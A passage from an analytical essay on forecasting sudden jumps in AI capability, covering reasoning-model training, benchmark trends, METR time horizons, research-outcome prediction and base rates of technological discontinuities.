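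For someone following the dating procedure, the comparison between model sizes is more discouraging than the plateau. The gain shrank from 7 points to 5 as the model grew. A straight line through these two results, plotted against the logarithm of model size, reaches zero at about 61 billion parameters. Two results are far too few to establish a trend, but Havrilla and colleagues also cite work from 2023 in which one round of the same method, run on several model sizes, gave smaller gains in larger models. In spring 2024, step 2 would therefore have suggested that better base models would make the method useless.

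GSM8K was probably the wrong test, since the best models already had little room to improve on it. Competition mathematics, where base models fail most of the time, left more room for improvement and gave models more reason to write at length. A forecaster who tests a method only on tasks that current models can nearly do may miss the tasks where it will matter.

The method that worked later also differed in some respects. DeepSeek introduced its RL algorithm, GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024) and applied it after supervised training, with good but not spectacular results. For R1-Zero it skipped the supervised stage, reasoning that human solutions might limit what the model would try. It allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, then doubled the limit late in training, when accuracy and answer length both jumped. The run took 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or 5.3 million attempts.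 Havrilla and colleagues had found that their runs levelled off after at most about a million attempts, on problems that need only a few lines of working.

It is therefore hard to say whether RL on correct answers was a known method waiting for better base models or a family of methods that included one good recipe nobody had published. The base model clearly mattered. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the result, lists an AIME 2024 score of 47.0% for DeepSeek's recipe on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, against 71.0% on DeepSeek's own, much larger base model. (The 71.0% comes from an earlier version of the DeepSeek paper, which later raised it to 77.9%.)

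But the same survey includes Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, which reached 56.4% by RL from its base model, beating a model more than four times its size. Xiaomi had presumably prepared the base model better for RL or improved the training recipe. A parameter threshold estimated from DeepSeek's results in January 2025 would have been out of date by May.

### What people expected before o1

Noam Brown and Ilya Sutskever disagreed in late 2021 about how far off the method was. Brown, who later worked on o1, describes their conversation over a meal in Latent Space's interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He told Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, that very advanced AI was a long way off because language models had no general way of reasoning, and he expected that finding one would take a long time. Sutskever agreed that they needed one but thought it might not be that hard.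 Brown didn't know that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on it.

Brown says conclusive signs came around October or November 2023. Even then, people at OpenAI argued about how much compute to move to the project. One colleague who left for a competitor before the release thought OpenAI was overestimating the project's importance, and changed their mind only after seeing how the new employer reacted to o1. Hunter Lightman, another of the researchers, said in an interview with Sequoia Capital that he was also less convinced at first.

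Brown thinks reasoning would have barely improved GPT-2, so base models had to reach some threshold before the method was useful. But he also thinks the method could have arrived earlier, and he doesn't believe better base models were the only reason it worked. Years of experimentation also mattered, and better and faster models made each experiment easier.

The public had some warning of o1, mostly from leaks. Reuters reported in 2023 that people inside OpenAI regarded a project called Q* as a breakthrough. In July 2024, Reuters described its successor, Strawberry, in a story carried by TechCentral. Two sources had seen demonstrations earlier that year, and more than a dozen researchers said that AI models had not yet achieved the kind of ability OpenAI was aiming for. The story also compared Strawberry to the *STaR* method, as Digital Trends noted. That same month, OpenAI's leaders told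 staff that they were "on the cusp" of the level their internal scale reserves for reasoning, according to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024). OpenAI released the first version of o1 on 12 September, as Metz (2024) reported for Bloomberg.

None of this was a forecast from base-model quality. The leaks reported that a method had already begun to work, which is much easier to interpret, and the earliest came about ten months before the release. Earlier in 2024, at least one essayist argued that developers could gain more from making models think longer than from making them bigger. That was right about the direction, but no one seems to have published a date for the change, derived from a threshold and a trend.

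### The date that the procedure gives

Later data can be used to estimate the forecast the procedure would have produced. RL on answers works only if the base model sometimes succeeds, so the threshold can be a success rate on competition problems. The hand-drawn curve for OTIS Mock AIME converts each rate into a level on the Epoch index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 130 on that index in June 2024, and the frontier had been gaining 6 points a year.

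| Success rate that RL needs | Index level | Date at 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 124 | mid-2023 |
| 3% | 127 | around the start of 2024 |
| 10% | 131 | late summer 2024 |
| 16% | 133 | end of 2024 |

The match between these dates and actual events is less impressive than it first looks, because some event fits whichever threshold one picks. OpenAI's conclusive signs came shortly before the second date, the first version of o1 came out close to the third, and DeepSeek published R1 just after the fourth. The choice between 1% and 16% moves the date by a year and a half, and nothing known at the time would have settled it. The index levels also describe finished models rather than base models.

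Hardly any of the inputs existed beforehand. Epoch AI published the index in 2025, and the problem set dates from December 2024. Zelikman and colleagues had said that a model must beat chance, but most of the work on how often a base model has to succeed came after RL's first big results.

A forecaster in early 2022 would have had to use a cruder measure, such as training compute. *STaR* had worked on a small model with easy problems, so the forecaster might have guessed that hard problems needed between ten and a thousand times the compute of GPT-3. At the trend of 4.8-fold growth a year, models would reach the required compute sometime between the end of 2021 and the end of 2024. GPT-4, at about 67 times GPT-3's compute, was within the guessed compute range, but so was almost every model that a large developer might have trained in those years.

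So the procedure fits the events mainly in hindsight. In 2022, a forecaster could have used it to justify predicting that learning from correct answers would probably become important within several years, but not to identify the year. That forecast would still have been better than what Brown expected in late 2021. Updating on the best published experiments in spring 2024 would have made the forecast worse just before the method succeeded.

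The procedure would have been more useful inside OpenAI, where researchers could run the method on each new base model and see the result privately. They had ten or eleven months between the conclusive signs and the release. An outsider can do the same only with open-weight models, and has to guess which version of a method to try.

### Picking methods in advance

Testing every method on the list against every base model is expensive, so forecasters would like to know which methods are worth testing. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) measured how well people and language models can predict from descriptions which of two research ideas will do better.

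One study tested whether a language model could predict which of two competing ideas from conference papers did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper, given the ideas without their results. The study used a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and connected to a search tool for papers. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea was newer than the model's training data, and the search tool returned only older papers.

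For comparison, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing and gave them 45 pairs from their own specialities. Five people judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each. The majority was right 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Counting only the best-performing expert on each topic, chosen after the results were in, raised accuracy to 60.0%, compared with 64.4% for the system.

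With 45 pairs, these percentages are 22, 27 and 29 correct answers. The 95% interval for the system is about 50% to 77%, so its lead over the best experts could easily be chance, and its lead over the majority is only seven pairs. The experts' result seems more interesting for a forecaster, because it shows that people who work on a topic could not tell from a description what would work, at least not in nine minutes.

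The system scored 77% on the full test set and 63.6% on unpublished ideas from another research project, which it could not have seen. The lower score is probably a better guide to real forecasting, because papers mostly report comparisons that their own new method wins, and a model may learn to recognise which idea is new. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won.

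According to the paper, leading models did no better than chance without fine-tuning. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 52%. This comparison slightly understates their ability, because Wen and colleagues counted a prediction as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the two ideas. A model guessing at random each time would score only 25% under that rule.

Fine-tuning also helped a strong model much more than a weak one. Training on the same data raised GPT-4.1's score by 25 points but the older GPT-3.5's by only 9, from 45.0% to 53.7%. The ability to predict research results may therefore itself depend on the base model, though GPT-4.1 also had the advantage of training on more recent research.

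A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), suggests that the predictor doesn't need to be large. It used 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and tested whether models could predict which idea would win on one particular benchmark. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters was right 77.1% of the time, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. A version that also explained its choice was right 71.4% of the time. The main test is weaker evidence of foresight than Wen and colleagues' test, because its ideas come from the same years as the training data.

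Accuracy on pairs overstates how well such a system could find the one method that matters. Suppose it chooses among eight methods through a knockout tournament, so the best one has to win three comparisons. If errors are independent, the best method wins the tournament 46% of the time at 77% accuracy per pair and 26% of the time at 63.6%, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. The system could still save a developer a lot of compute, since it only has to shorten the list of candidates.

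These studies are only partly relevant to dating a jump, though, because they compare ideas on the models that researchers had at the time. A method below its viability threshold loses such comparisons until base models become good enough. A predictor trained on papers up to early 2024, in which RL for reasoning did only moderately well, might well have ranked it low. A more relevant test would give the predictor descriptions of two methods and two base models, one of them stronger than any in its training data, and have it predict whether the method that works better on the weaker model would also work better on the stronger one.

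## From a working method to the size of the jump

A forecaster who has picked the right method and the right year still has to say which scores will rise and how far. On the logistic curve, a score depends on a(θ − b), the distance between a model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Suppose a new method raises this quantity by 2 on three benchmarks that differ only in difficulty:

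| Benchmark | a(θ − b) before | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| Far too hard | −6 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Nearly solved | +4 | 98.2% | 99.8% |

The odds of success rise by a factor of e² (about 7.4) in every row, but only the top row looks like a jump. If the hard benchmark has 50 problems, the model will still usually solve one or none. On the nearly solved benchmark, the failure rate drops from 1.8% to about 0.25%, which few people would notice on a chart. But if a benchmark required the model to complete 50 such tasks in a row, its success rate would jump from 40% to 88%.

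If the method adds 1.5 or 2.5 instead of 2, the first benchmark ends at 38% or 62%, while the other two hardly change. On a new benchmark, the starting point is also uncertain. When a model fails all 100 problems, its true success rate could be 3% or 0.001%. Raising a(θ − b) by 2 would take a 3% rate to 19% but leave a 0.001% rate at practically zero. Partial hints like those van Adrichem and colleagues used might distinguish these cases beforehand.

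The table also assumes that the method helps equally on all three benchmarks. Real methods help more on some benchmarks than on others, as the uneven gains from reasoning models show.

### What reasoning training was worth

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) expresses the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. It fits an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for one family of ordinary models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and finds the compute at which that curve reaches the reasoning model's score. Dividing that figure by the compute of the reasoning model's ordinary counterpart gives the gain.

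For o1 and its likely predecessor GPT-4o, this gives a gain on GPQA Diamond equivalent to about nine times more compute. Across several pairs of models on GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, the estimates range from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Josephson quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that developers often find improvements worth about 1.2 times more compute, sometimes 2 times, and only rarely 10 times. The central estimate therefore puts reasoning training in the rarest group, at least on these benchmarks.

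If effective compute grows ten- to thirtyfold a year, a tenfold gain equals eight to twelve months of progress. The initial step of 4.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index is similar in size, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate of 6 points a year. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the index includes some of the same benchmarks and because a range of 1- to 100-fold covers anything from no gain to two years of progress.

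Small errors in scores also cause large errors in the gain. Suppose a family's scores rise by 1 on the logistic scale for each tenfold increase in compute, and the ordinary model scores 50%. A reasoning model that scores 73% has a gain of about 10. The gain would be 7 if it had scored 70%, and 14 if it had scored 76%.

Part of the gain comes from longer answers rather than training. To separate the two, Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming the newer model is the older one plus some reasoning training. Training and extended thinking contributed about equally. Since the two gains multiply, a tenfold total gain means roughly 3.2-fold from each. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers 10 to 20 times longer, so someone who can't generate answers that long would get only the gain from training.

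The fitted curve also has a bias in the other direction. Newer models in a family usually have better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but the curve is fitted as if compute produced all of their improvement. This makes the curve too steep, so it understates how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match the reasoning model.

### Which benchmarks gained little

Reasoning models did essentially no better than ordinary models on about a tenth of the benchmarks where Epoch AI had results for both. On most of the others, they scored more than 5 percentage points higher. The exceptions include GeoBench, which tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly also found hardly any gain in personal writing from o1-preview, the first version of o1.

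Epoch AI thinks RL probably tends to work best where software can check the answer, but this doesn't hold for every benchmark. Several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which tests creative, open-ended answers, even though GPT-4.5 has a reputation for good writing and probably used more training compute. Difficulty with images doesn't explain the exceptions either, because reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, another benchmark that involves images.

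Even among benchmarks with checkable answers, the gain varied a lot. With its largest thinking allowance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute-equivalent gain was four times as large on OTIS Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. A forecaster who had known the average gain in advance would still have been wrong by a factor of two or more on individual benchmarks. The average may also be too high for work outside benchmarks, since benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to score.

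### Forecasting scores without knowing the method

An alternative is to ignore the method and extend the trend in scores. Pimpale and colleagues backtested their six ways of doing this on 38 language models and six benchmarks. The one-step methods fit an S-curve relating scores directly to training compute or release date, while the two-step methods first extend a linear trend in general ability and then predict scores from it.

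They used two measures of ability. One is the main factor behind a model's scores across benchmarks, as in the work of Ruan and colleagues. The other is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people pick the better of two models' answers. Elo has no maximum, so it remains useful after models reach the top scores on benchmarks, but a rating is only meaningful relative to those of other models on the site.

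For the backtest, they sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the fit and repeated. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for models that set a record, in percentage points:

| Route to the score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
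| Through the main benchmark factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best route started from the release date, even though the date doesn't show how a developer built a model. Date works for record-setting models because each one is at least as good as the last. In a separate test on all models, date was the worst predictor, with an error of 14.6 points against 10.2 for compute. Developers release small, cheap models all the time, so a recent date doesn't imply high ability.

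An error of 8 points is less impressive than it sounds, because some test periods lasted only two months, which gave scores little time to move, and there were few record-setting models to test on. Nearly all the models also came from the years when larger pretraining runs drove progress, so the backtest shows little about what happens when a method such as RL drives it instead.

Pimpale and colleagues then predicted three benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that work through a task with software tools. They tested 17 models with a simple set of tools and prompts and extended the trend, using release date and Elo. They made a second forecast that also drew on the best results from public leaderboards. The predictions for January 2026 were:

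| Benchmark | Task | Simple tools | Best public setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing real software bugs | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | cybersecurity challenges | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering (human expert = 1) | 0.73 | no forecast |

The gap between the two SWE-Bench forecasts is 33 points, four times the error of the best method in the backtest. It comes entirely from the software around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple tools and 62% with the best public setup, a shift of 1.2 on the logistic scale. Forecasting an agent benchmark therefore requires predicting how hard people will work on tools and prompts, as well as how good models will be.

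An early check suggests that the higher SWE-Bench forecast was somewhat too optimistic. In the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a commenter put the best score at about 75% in August 2025, up from about 64% in April. That is a rise of 0.13 a month on the logistic scale, but reaching 87% by January would have required 0.16 a month from August.

Pimpale and colleagues had worried that their forecast would be too low, because their method left out the gains from reasoning. One possible reason it was too high instead is that they assumed a perfect agent could score 100%. If a tenth of the problems were faulty and impossible to solve, the forecast would be 78%.

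Their predicted dates are much less certain than the scores make them seem. They expected the best setups to reach 90% on SWE-Bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. They expected AI to match the human expert on RE-Bench around December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Testing for a change of pace

A method can raise scores once, or it can make them rise faster from then on. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for a change of pace on four measures of progress: the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, the coding benchmark that allows only five submissions. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time, and its logarithm grows roughly in a straight line.

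The eight candidate curves were a single straight line, a line with at most one bend, separate lines for reasoning and ordinary models, and five curves that steepen over time. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. More flexible curves nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the candidates on data that hadn't been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a cutoff, measured the curve's errors over the next six months, moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated. It also checked whether leaving out a single model, or a tenth of the days in the daily versions of the data, would change which curve predicted best.

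Separate lines did best on the first three measures, with the reasoning models' line two to three times as steep. But some of the steepening curves did almost as well. Separate lines imply that progress will continue at its new, faster pace, while a steepening curve implies that it will keep getting faster. None of the eight candidates describes a speed-up that later fades, so the test couldn't have favoured that possibility even if it were true.

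On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. If that is because developers haven't aimed much of their recent RL at coding with such limited attempts and tools, a forecaster needs to know how many attempts and which tools a coding benchmark allows, as well as whether a method improves coding. The data also made a break hard to find. Epoch AI set its first cutoff for this measure at January 2025, four months after the first reasoning models came out, so even the earliest fits could include models from both sides of the supposed break.

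The three measures that did speed up consist largely of mathematics and programming. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### How long the faster pace lasts

Most of the gain from reasoning models came after the initial step. In Epoch AI's September 2026 refit of its two lines, the line for reasoning models was about 18 index points above the old line, extended to 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The initial step accounts for only a quarter of that gap. If the faster pace had lasted just one year, the gap would have stopped growing at 12 or 13 points. The forecast size of a jump therefore depends heavily on how long the faster pace is expected to last.

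One popular argument in 2025 was that the faster pace had to be temporary, because RL compute was catching up with pretraining compute and could then grow only as fast as the whole budget. If RL compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows a hundredfold a year while pretraining compute grows fivefold, it catches up in about eighteen months. Its growth then drops to fivefold a year, about a third of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale. For a developer who began in September 2024, the slowdown would come around March 2026.

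On this view, developers keep the gains they have already made, but growth returns to its old rate. Before 2024, METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months. After two years of doubling every three and a half months, it would be about ten times longer than under the old trend, a one-time gain equal to two extra years of progress at the old rate. Some forecasters expected a gain of less than a year.

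The Epoch index had not slowed down by the summer of 2026. The table gives the pace between record-setting models, and the last two rows show how much it depends on the dates chosen:

| Period | From | To | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to August 2025 | o1-mini (136.6) | GPT-5 (150.0) | 14.8 |
| August 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5 (150.0) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 14.9 |
| April to October 2025 | o3 (147.1) | GPT-5 Pro (150.3) | 6.8 |
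| October 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5 Pro (150.3) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 18.2 |

Progress was faster in the eight months after October 2025 than at any other time in the period, although someone looking at the six months before could reasonably have concluded that RL had caught up and progress had returned to its old rate. Most of these index values are uncertain by 2 or 3 points, so half a year of data is too little to distinguish a slowdown from noise. No model beat Claude Fable 5 between June and the end of August 2026, which left the record 2.7 points below the trend line. But the record had been further below it in mid-November 2025, and new models closed that gap within a month.

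If the gains from RL did run out, something else may have replaced them, such as better base models, which OpenAI's falling pretraining loss suggests. We can't tell from the index whether one method kept working or a second one followed it. In the second case, the burst from RL ended roughly on schedule, and the forecaster's mistake was missing the method that came next.

Forecasts of time horizons made during this period missed in both directions. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) looks back at arguments that scaled-up RL might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, almost two doublings short. RL had grown a great deal, but progress that year was only about 50% faster than the historical rate.

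Cotra (2026) then described the opposite mistake in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, Cotra had predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 hours as a low estimate. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was already at about 12 hours. The 95% interval for that figure is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests contained few tasks that long. At one doubling every four months, this interval covers more than a year of progress, so time horizons had become too imprecise to show whether progress was slowing.

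### METR's update of November 2026

METR responded with a harder test suite that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

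That is evidence against a complete stall, but growth could still have slowed, because doubling every seven months is exponential too. METR's study of Anthropic, published two weeks earlier, is stronger evidence against the slowdown that the catch-up argument implies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the study found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times.

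The public Epoch data also suggest an acceleration for Anthropic's models, though the evidence is weaker. The score of Anthropic's best released model rose 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and 22.4 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5, a 1.7-fold acceleration. Including the following summer, when Anthropic set no new record, reduces this to 1.3-fold.

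METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research, but it cited no decisive evidence for this, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the claim. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks some of the recent speed-up came from RL making progress easier, without extra research effort. If so, RL was still contributing to faster progress well after its introduction.

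Some of the earlier acceleration in time horizons may come from measuring them in human working time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o's horizon in May 2024 was about 9 minutes, so the models that followed still had part of this easier range to cover when reasoning training arrived. This can't explain the acceleration in the Epoch index, which doesn't use human working times.

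Uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks affects the horizons more than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At four months per doubling, an error that large would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

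Gains have been smaller on METR's open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgment and are hard to turn into an automatic reward for RL. A forecaster who applied the growth in coding horizons to this kind of work would have predicted a jump that has not happened.

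The gap may be just as large in ordinary research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or twenty months of progress at the recent pace. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation implied, so twenty months might not be enough to close the gap. Some of the difference may come from the extrapolation, which converts index scores into horizons that METR never measured.

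## Unlisted methods, hidden data and the small number of past cases

The procedure for dating a jump starts from a list of known methods, so it can predict only jumps that come from those methods. A forecaster could estimate every listed method's threshold perfectly and still miss the next jump if that jump comes from a technique that nobody has published or that looked too unpromising to list.

How serious this gap is depends on how often jumps come from new kinds of method. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a way to estimate such things while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The same formula estimates how likely the next animal in a survey is to belong to a species the survey hasn't yet found. If a sample has n observations, and n₁ of them belong to kinds that appear only once, then

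chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ n₁/n

Each of the n observations in the sample is equally likely to have come last. The last one was of a new kind only if no other observation in the sample shares its kind. This is true of n₁ observations, so the probability that the last one was of a new kind is n₁/n. The Good–Turing formula assumes that the next observation has the same probability of being of a new kind.

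Suppose AI has had five method-driven jumps. The number is invented, because there is no agreed list. If each jump came from a different method, the estimate is 5/5, so the next jump is almost certain to come from a method that has never caused one. If one method caused two of the five jumps, the estimate falls to 3/5. If two methods caused two jumps each, it falls to 1/5.

The answer therefore depends heavily on how one classifies the cases. Reasoning models are hard to classify because, as Epoch AI notes, they brought several changes at once. If they count as an advance in RL, they can be grouped with the game-playing systems of the 2010s, but if they count as an advance in long written reasoning, they are the only case of their kind.

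Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) propose a correction to the Good–Turing estimate in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, for small samples in which many kinds appear only once. It moves the estimate towards 50%, more strongly when such kinds are more common. In their worked example, a language model answers the same question 15 times and gives six different answers, three of them only once. The Good–Turing estimate is 3/15, or 20%, and the corrected estimate is 20.4%. They set the true figure at 21%.

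The correction does little for a sample of five. With the same settings, it would lower an estimate of 3/5 by less than half a percentage point. It would leave 5/5 unchanged, because it shrinks the log-odds, and the log-odds of 100% are infinite. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the unseen share works for every distribution, so there is no general fix.

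A forecaster can list a method that has never caused a jump. For example, RL on correct answers was public for years before o1. Even if every jump came from a new kind of method, a forecaster could anticipate some of them, depending on how many of those methods someone had already described.

### How much progress comes from ideas already in print

A public contest gives a rough idea of that share. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR (2026) classified every record by the source of its idea. Techniques taken directly from a paper or software library sped up training 6.7-fold, existing ideas that contributors substantially modified 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the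 contest 1.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, inventions account for about 14% of the total speed-up.

Someone tracking published methods might have anticipated most of that progress, but probably less than 86% of it, because METR's category of imported ideas includes tools that didn't exist when the contest began. Record 12, for example, gained 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a software tool that had just come out.

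Inventions also became more common once contributors had caught up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. That invention was Muon, an optimiser that no earlier list of methods could have included. Developers have since used it outside the contest, in large models such as Kimi K2.

The share of jumps that surprise a forecaster also depends on how far ahead they forecast. A new technique often starts out worse than the one it replaces, and in a closely watched field people tend to hear of it before it overtakes the older one. A method missing from a forecaster's list two years before a jump may therefore be on it six months before.

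### What five cases can show

Suppose a researcher looks back at five jumps and finds that four followed a visible threshold. The observed share is 80%, but the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 28% to 99%. The chance of seeing four or more such jumps in five would be 2.5% if the true share were at the bottom of that interval, and the chance of seeing four or fewer would be 2.5% if it were at the top.

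So the same five cases fit a world in which thresholds give warning of nearly every jump and one in which they miss most of them. A perfect record would not settle it either, because five out of five is compatible with a true share as low as 48%. More cases narrow the range slowly:

| Jumps that followed a visible threshold | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% |
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
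| 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 66% to 90% |

At one method-driven jump a year, it would take 50 years to reach the last row. Splitting events into smaller ones doesn't help, because the cases have to be independent. Several companies released reasoning models within months of each other, but those releases are evidence about one family of methods and should probably count as one case.

### Methods that crossed a threshold and failed

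These intervals also assume that the cases are a random sample, which they almost certainly aren't, because people remember the methods that worked. Suppose that 36 other methods also reached their predicted thresholds in the years of the four successes but produced no jump. Then only one warning in ten would have been correct, and a researcher who studied only the jumps would not know about the false alarms.

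METR notes in its analysis of the speedrun that the record contains only the ideas that worked, and nobody knows how many failed attempts came before them. In July, METR (2026) said that public reports of AI systems contributing to research are similarly biased towards successes. DeepSeek is one of the few large developers to have published an account of failed attempts, describing how it gave up on trained verifiers and tree search.

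Hindsight also makes thresholds look easier to spot than they were. Once a method has worked, anyone can label the weakest model it worked on as the threshold. For a method that has never worked, there is no such model, so nobody can say when it should have started working unless someone recorded a predicted threshold in advance.

A fair sample would have to start from methods instead of jumps and choose them without regard to how they turned out, for example by taking every RL technique presented at one conference in a given year. Somebody would have to record a threshold for each technique before any model reached it, along with a date after which the technique would count as a failure.

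The study would also have to choose its benchmarks in advance, because a test that appears after a jump, as OTIS Mock AIME did, may be in the sample only because of the jump. Developers would have to report failed runs in enough detail for others to tell whether the method or its execution was at fault. Researchers could start with old conference proceedings, if the people setting the thresholds read only what was in print at the time and didn't know which methods had succeeded. It would be hard to find people who didn't know this about a method as famous as RL on correct answers.

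### Base rates that ignore inputs

Another option is to ignore methods and inputs altogether and ask how often large jumps happen. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, built a model of this kind. They first studied speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible, because its records are plentiful and have dates. They then applied a similar model to machine-learning benchmarks, measuring each new record by how far it lowered the log-odds of an error:

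log(improvement) = α + β × log(t) + ε

Here t is the improvement's position in the sequence, α is the starting level for that benchmark and ε is random error. The fitted β is about −0.57, so the typical improvement shrinks by about a third each time the number of improvements doubles. The random error is large, with a standard deviation of about 1, so the top of the 95% range for the next improvement is about 54 times the bottom.

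The term a(θ − b) in the logistic curve is also in log-odds, so these improvements are easy to convert into scores. If the typical next improvement is 0.2 and the best model scores 12%, the next record will typically be about 14%. With an improvement at the top of the 95% range, the next record would be about 37%.

Erdil and Sevilla conclude that an improvement ten times larger than recent ones comes about once in 50 improvements. Their worked example actually uses a factor of 7.4. For a full factor of ten, the same model gives something between once in 60 and once in 95, depending on how one rounds the random error, so once in 50 is better read as an upper limit. (They say "at most" in their own conclusion.)

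The rate is per improvement, so a benchmark whose record improves five times a year would have such a jump about once a decade. A hundred benchmarks like it would have about ten a year between them, so someone who looks for jumps after the fact will find some.

The model is based on little data. The dataset covers 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks, with no more than 13 improvements on any one benchmark. It ends in November 2021, before any of the reasoning and RL models discussed here. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* calls the evidence tentative. Still, when Erdil and Sevilla held back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted it, the model's error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no change.

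The model also treats every large improvement as a one-off. A few of the 25 speedrunning series show a trend break, after which progress stays faster, but none clearly shows two. Erdil and Sevilla judged that too few to model. This is a serious gap for AI, because most of the gain from reasoning models came from a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

The research group AI Impacts examined 38 trends in older technologies, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, and found ten events that each clearly added more than a century's worth. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress. In fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump, though many of these jumps were smaller or less certain than the ten.

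Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, clear jump, and the average rate of such jumps was about 0.1% per trend per year. AI Impacts (2015) describes its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are, because its researchers chose trends they thought might contain one.

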